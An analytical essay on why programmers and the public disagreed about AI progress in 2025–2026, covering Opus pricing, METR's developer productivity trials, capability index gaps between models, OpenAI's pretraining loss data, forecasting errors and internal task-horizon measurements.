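Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two-thirds, from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens. It also removed the special usage caps on Opus for subscribers. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. Sonnet's output tokens were priced lower, at $15 per million, but Opus's output for the same score still cost about 60% less.

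Many people who had been using Sonnet to save money probably switched to Opus after the price cut, which made the jump they experienced larger. The price cut doesn't explain Karpathy's claim well, because a lower price would not have made agents start working. Ford was already using Claude Code when he noticed the improvement.

#### The holidays

Fowler thought the Christmas break reinforced the change, because people who were normally too busy had a couple of weeks to try the new models. This is the simplest explanation for Lambert's delay. It also fits Willison's change of mind, since he had a few more weeks to compare the models on more tasks. But if the agents had kept failing, the extra time would have convinced people that they weren't worth using, and Ford dated the improvement to November, before the holidays.

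#### Imitation

The accounts are not independent evidence. Fowler quotes Willison, Willison collected other people's posts under a label for the "November 2025 inflection", and Lambert began by remarking on the "incredible amount of hype" online. Programmers who expect a breakthrough may attempt harder tasks, persist longer and remember the successes, while those who notice no improvement may assume they are using the agent badly and keep quiet.

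One programmer in an online discussion saw "basically no change since August". This programmer had first written a detailed specification and a step-by-step plan, then tried giving Opus 4.5 a free hand instead. Neither approach worked. Another programmer, who worked on a million lines of existing code, replied that Opus 4.5 had made agents worth using for 80% to 90% of code changes. It had converted about 2,000 lines of tests to a new format with little guidance, while Sonnet 4.5 had made more mistakes and had to correct itself.

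The threshold account can explain this disagreement because the two programmers were doing different work. The first was building a note-taking app from scratch, and the second was mostly reorganising existing code that had tests to catch errors. But the account didn't predict who would be satisfied. Lambert thought agents were much easier to use when building from scratch, which is where the first programmer failed. If each person can have a different threshold, the account fits almost any set of reactions, so these stories are weak support for it.

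The most plausible explanation is that the models improved enough to make agents worthwhile for more tasks, and that the lower price, the holidays and other people's enthusiasm led many programmers to discover this at the same time. No experiment has separated these causes.

### How well programmers judge their own speed

A trial by METR in early 2025 gives a reason to distrust programmers' impressions (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed,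 most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had taken about 80 minutes with it, but they had taken 119. Expert forecasts were no more accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning specialists 38%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% range of 2% to 39% longer, but even a 2% increase is far from the roughly 20% reduction the developers perceived.

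Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that could explain the slowdown, including faults in the experiment, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed. Several were specific to the setting, such as the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' strict quality standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The researchers warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models.

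The trial casts more doubt on claims about time saved than on claims that agents can produce working programs. Developers can only judge the time they saved by imagining how long the same task would have taken without AI, while it is easier to check whether a program works. Karpathy's claim that agents now work is therefore more credible than Ford's estimate that one of his weekend projects would once have cost a client $350,000, especially since no client had to accept the result.

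METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility of no effect. The figures also combine work from different months, so they can't show whether anything changed in November.

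METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have driven some developers away. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task had taken.

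The refusals are a sign of how much opinion had changed, but the first trial showed that such opinions can be wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data to test whether developers could at least tell where AI would help. It found that AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted large savings. Their forecasts seem to have been somewhat informative, even if they exaggerated the benefit.

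Later evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect, though among a very different group of programmers. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

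## 2026: why users disagree about how fast AI is improving

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy wrote that "there is a growing gap in understanding of AI capability," according to Axios' *The three realities of AI*. He argued that people were drawing very different conclusions about AI because they were looking at different things. Coding agents had, in his words, started to work four months earlier.

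Karpathy gave two reasons. First, many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year and still judged AI by it. Second, even people who paid $200 a month for the best models would see little change if they used them for search, writing or advice, because the largest recent gains were in programming, mathematics and research. Programming is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether code passes its tests. Businesses also pay more for help with programming, so AI companies put more staff on it.

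A better model should change people's minds if they are unimpressed because they use weak models. If the reason is what they ask, it will make little difference until they bring it a hard technical problem.

### How far behind the weaker models are

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant 12 days later. Epoch AI scores them at 158.7 and 143.6 on the ECI, and their error ranges are more than ten points apart. At the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, the 15-point gap equals about 13 months of progress. This estimate fits the earlier scores, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored higher than Instant on 31 March 2025. By this measure, someone using Instant in May 2026 had a model roughly as capable as the best one available in spring 2025.

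This gap is between two models, and Epoch's data don't cover which customers used which one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, free users mostly got a fast model, and Instant's name suggests it filled the same role. If so, many free users were about a year behind. The gap between a company's models is sometimes narrower. In July 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 that scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. A user given the weakest would have been only about four months behind the strongest.

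ChatGPT's voice mode was much further behind. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that when users asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, it answered April 2024. He concluded that it ran on a GPT-4o-era model. A model's stated cutoff can be wrong, and the voice model has no ECI score. But if it was about as capable as GPT-4o, it was about 30 points behind the best released model, or just over two years of progress.

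Voice mode matters for public opinion because its failures make good videos. Karpathy mentioned clips in which it struggled to decide whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Willison thought people would naturally assume the AI they could talk to was the smartest. Someone who saw such a clip in 2026 could mistake two-year-old AI for current AI.

Most ChatGPT users did not pay. In July 2026, OpenAI had more than 50 million paying subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. About one in 18 users therefore paid, and only some of them used coding agents. Even paying users couldn't always use the best model. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 versions, only to selected partners. Claude Fable 5 set the ECI record in June, but American export controls kept it offline worldwide for nearly three weeks that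 month.

There is less evidence that better access changes people's minds. Karpathy passed on a suggestion that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, caused so much excitement because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agents. Nobody seems to have tested this. According to Axios, Anthropic found in March that experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. They may have learned to use the models better, but people who had little success may also have given up before becoming experienced.

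### What people ask chatbots to do

About 49% of American adults used AI chatbots in 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026). The most common use, Axios notes, was searching for basic information, which people had been doing with Google for two decades.

The ECI formula shows why such users might not notice a better model. The table gives the expected scores of GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 on three tests. The middle test is ARC-AGI, and the other two are invented tests with the same slope, 0.21, but different difficulties.

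| Test | Difficulty | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 120 | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Like ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 40% | 94% |
| Hard | 165 | 1% | 21% |

On questions like those in the easy test, Instant gets about one in 140 wrong and GPT-5.5 almost none. Someone who asks five such questions a day would get a wrong answer from Instant about once a month, and would have to recognise the error to notice the difference. Someone whose problems are like those in the middle row would notice on the first day. The two halves of Karpathy's argument therefore depend on each other, because using a weak model misleads people only about tasks it can't already do well.

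In real searches, the answer to a question about recent news depends on what the search tool finds, and a model can write a fluent answer from a bad page. The formula doesn't measure how often this happens.

People who see little improvement in their own chatbot may still think AI is developing quickly. Pew found that 63% of Americans thought it was advancing too quickly, while 16% expected it to benefit society over the next 20 years. "Too quickly" depends on how fast people want AI to change, so the answers don't measure how much progress people think there has been. They suggest, though, that many people's worries don't depend on being impressed by ChatGPT. Axios describes a group of "resisters" who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it.

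### Mathematics and everyday writing

Mathematics is the clearest example of a large gain that most people had no reason to notice. In July 2025, when Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the hardest set of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier. That month, an AI model also solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

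Tier 4 scores rose faster than AI capability in general. On the simplified ECI curve from the LessWrong post about benchmarks as sensors, a Tier 4 score of 5%, the record in July 2025, corresponds to an ECI of about 147. A score of 97.6% corresponds to about 180, a gain of 33 points in 14 months. At 14 points a year, the frontier would have gained 16 points in that time. Epoch AI's trend line reaches only 166 by late September, and at that ECI the curve predicts a Tier 4 score of about 70%.

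Mathematics therefore seems to have advanced about twice as fast as the index as a whole. The exact ratio is unreliable, because scores near the ceiling give poor estimates and the revision may have removed faulty problems that no model could have solved. But even if 97.6% corresponded to an ECI of only 170, mathematics would still have been ahead of the trend.

Automatic checking is only part of the explanation. WeirdML V2 also marks its tasks automatically, but progress on it did not speed up with reasoning models. Epoch AI suggested that this may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at it. If that is right, Karpathy's commercial explanation matters as much as his technical one, because developers choose which checkable work to train their models on.

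Evidence about writing and advice is much thinner, partly because nobody can mark them as reliably as a proof. Some of it suggests that users can find a new model worse to work with even when it is technically stronger. Willison (2026) describes the early reaction to GPT-6.2 Astra in November as mixed, with several complaints that its communication style was confusing. He quotes a reviewer, Theo Browne, who asked it to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. After two hours, it stopped to ask which of two cryptically named video files another part of its own system should use. Few people in 2024 would have given a model two hours of such work, but Browne had no way to answer its question.

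Researchers could test Karpathy's claim about everyday use by having people compare answers from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 to ordinary users' recent questions, with the models' names hidden. If he is right, votes would be nearly even for search, writing and advice, but GPT-5.5 would have a large lead in programming. Earlier preference votes on GPT-4 had that pattern, with GPT-4's lead much larger in programming games than in film recommendations, but they involved older models and an AI judge. If people clearly preferred GPT-5.5's advice too, access would explain more of the disagreement than Karpathy thought.

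### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of how well its base models predict text, which seemed to show a much more sudden change than the ECI did. They appeared in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He argued that AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and he wanted companies to use this measure of prediction in shared safety standards.

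A base model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −average over tokens of log(probability given to the actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both.

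Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines that met at a date chosen to match the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the calculation. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

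Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026) gives values of 0.99 and 0.91 for those models. The loss then hardly changed for almost three years, apart from a dip with GPT-4.5. By November 2026 it was 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for the unreleased model. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4 and 47% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

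#### Why a lower loss has no fixed meaning for a user

The pretraining loss describes the base model, before reinforcement learning, and most people never use a base model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. His figures, as listed by 极客慢生活 (2026) in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, compare OpenAI's pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index. Epoch gives these four models similar scores.

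| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability. Capability also rose across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 130 to 140, while loss stayed nearly the same.

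A model's average loss can also improve without the model being right more often. Suppose two models each choose between two tokens by picking the one they give the higher probability. The first always gives the correct token a probability of 60%, so it is always right, and its loss is 0.51. The second gives the correct token 99% nine times out of ten and 40% the tenth time. Its loss is 0.10, but it is wrong 10% of the time. A user who needs every choice to be right is better off with the first model, despite its higher loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves more generally that perplexity can be an unsuitable measure for choosing between models.

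The value also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 200 on a passage, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 220, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.91, even though they predicted the passage equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A larger set of possible tokens usually means fewer tokens per text, so a missing correction could have hidden some improvement in 2024. It wouldn't explain a fall that began in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

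Companies also test on different data, so only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was flat.

On OpenAI's chart, the range of future losses from 0.68 to 0.70 has only a question mark beside it. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said he did not know what abilities models would have at those losses, 新智元 reports.

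#### What changed in early 2026

Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break like the one in the loss data. METR researchers proposed what they call only a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Apart from their loss, models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. OpenAI may have made most of its progress this way before 2026 and a larger share through better base models since then, so total progress stayed close to a straight line.

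As the slowdown reports of late 2024 suggested, OpenAI's base models improved very little during the flat years, but reasoning models kept capability rising. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the new data as evidence that initial training still had room to improve.

It is less clear whether the faster rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years and was now catching up. Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the fall is steep because delayed progress arrived all at once, which will not recur. This fits the timing well, but gw presented it as the default explanation until someone finds a better one and did not claim to have proved it. Toby Ord raised a third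 possibility, that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted its test sample was small.

GPT-5.3 Codex set the ECI record in February 2026, but it was about a point below Epoch's trend line. A user who noticed nothing special that month had therefore not missed a sudden rise in general capability.

### Whether forecasts kept pace

Forecasts test people's beliefs about AI progress better than their descriptions of how AI feels to them. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader would have done fairly well by expecting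 what company leaders predicted for the next six months to take six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
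| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd had expected higher scores than most people on the first two questions, so the typical forecast was even further off than his. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054, some 28 years too late. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

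Karpathy's argument doesn't easily explain these errors, because AI researchers know about the best models and most work in a technical field. Access and subject matter can explain why someone hasn't noticed what AI can already do, but people also have to judge how fast it is changing. Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted progress halfway between the old and new rates. He also thought about scores in percentage points, when multiples are more useful at the bottom of the scale.

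The ECI formula supports his second point. On a test with a slope of 0.21, a rise from 2% to 4% takes a 3.4-point gain in capability. A rise from 10% to 20% takes 3.9 points, while a rise from 10% to 12% takes only 1.0. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two percentage points next time will be far too pessimistic.

Todd's comparison has weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to discuss and was one of the people he scored. Several of the questions were about mathematics and programming, where AI was advancing fastest, so they made forecasters look more pessimistic than a broader set might have. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may also have been too optimistic. The last row of the table also shows that most forecasters were right that the economy would not have changed much by then.

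### Reasons to see little change

The economic effects can be small even if AI has become much more capable. If AI halved the time taken by 5.7% of work tasks, it would save about 3% of working time, assuming those tasks were of average length. Few people outside the most affected jobs would notice that. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman said in August 2026 that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He blamed the economy's inertia, saying that people keep using the same tools and buying from the same companies.

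The people who build the models also find them much less reliable at real work than at tests, which conflicts with Altman's assumption that the models are ready and people are slow to use them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the frontier in September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

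Part of the gap comes from comparing the best available model with the models the companies had studied. When Naam matched the models, the extrapolated horizons were still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Karpathy had used this ability to check work automatically to explain why AI had improved so much in programming. Much of the work may be hard to check even in a technical field.

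One objection is that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. This matters a lot at a success rate of 80%. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any task length. A low internal horizon could be due to impossible tasks as much as to the model's limits. People at work still have to deal with such tasks, though, and a model that spends an hour on one before failing wastes their time.

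Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Impossible tasks alone would not explain this, because a constant share of them would shorten the horizon without necessarily slowing its growth. The slow growth may mean that benchmark gains carried over poorly to real research. But four months is a short period, and employees may also have given the stronger models vaguer and harder work, which would have held down the success rate even as the models improved.
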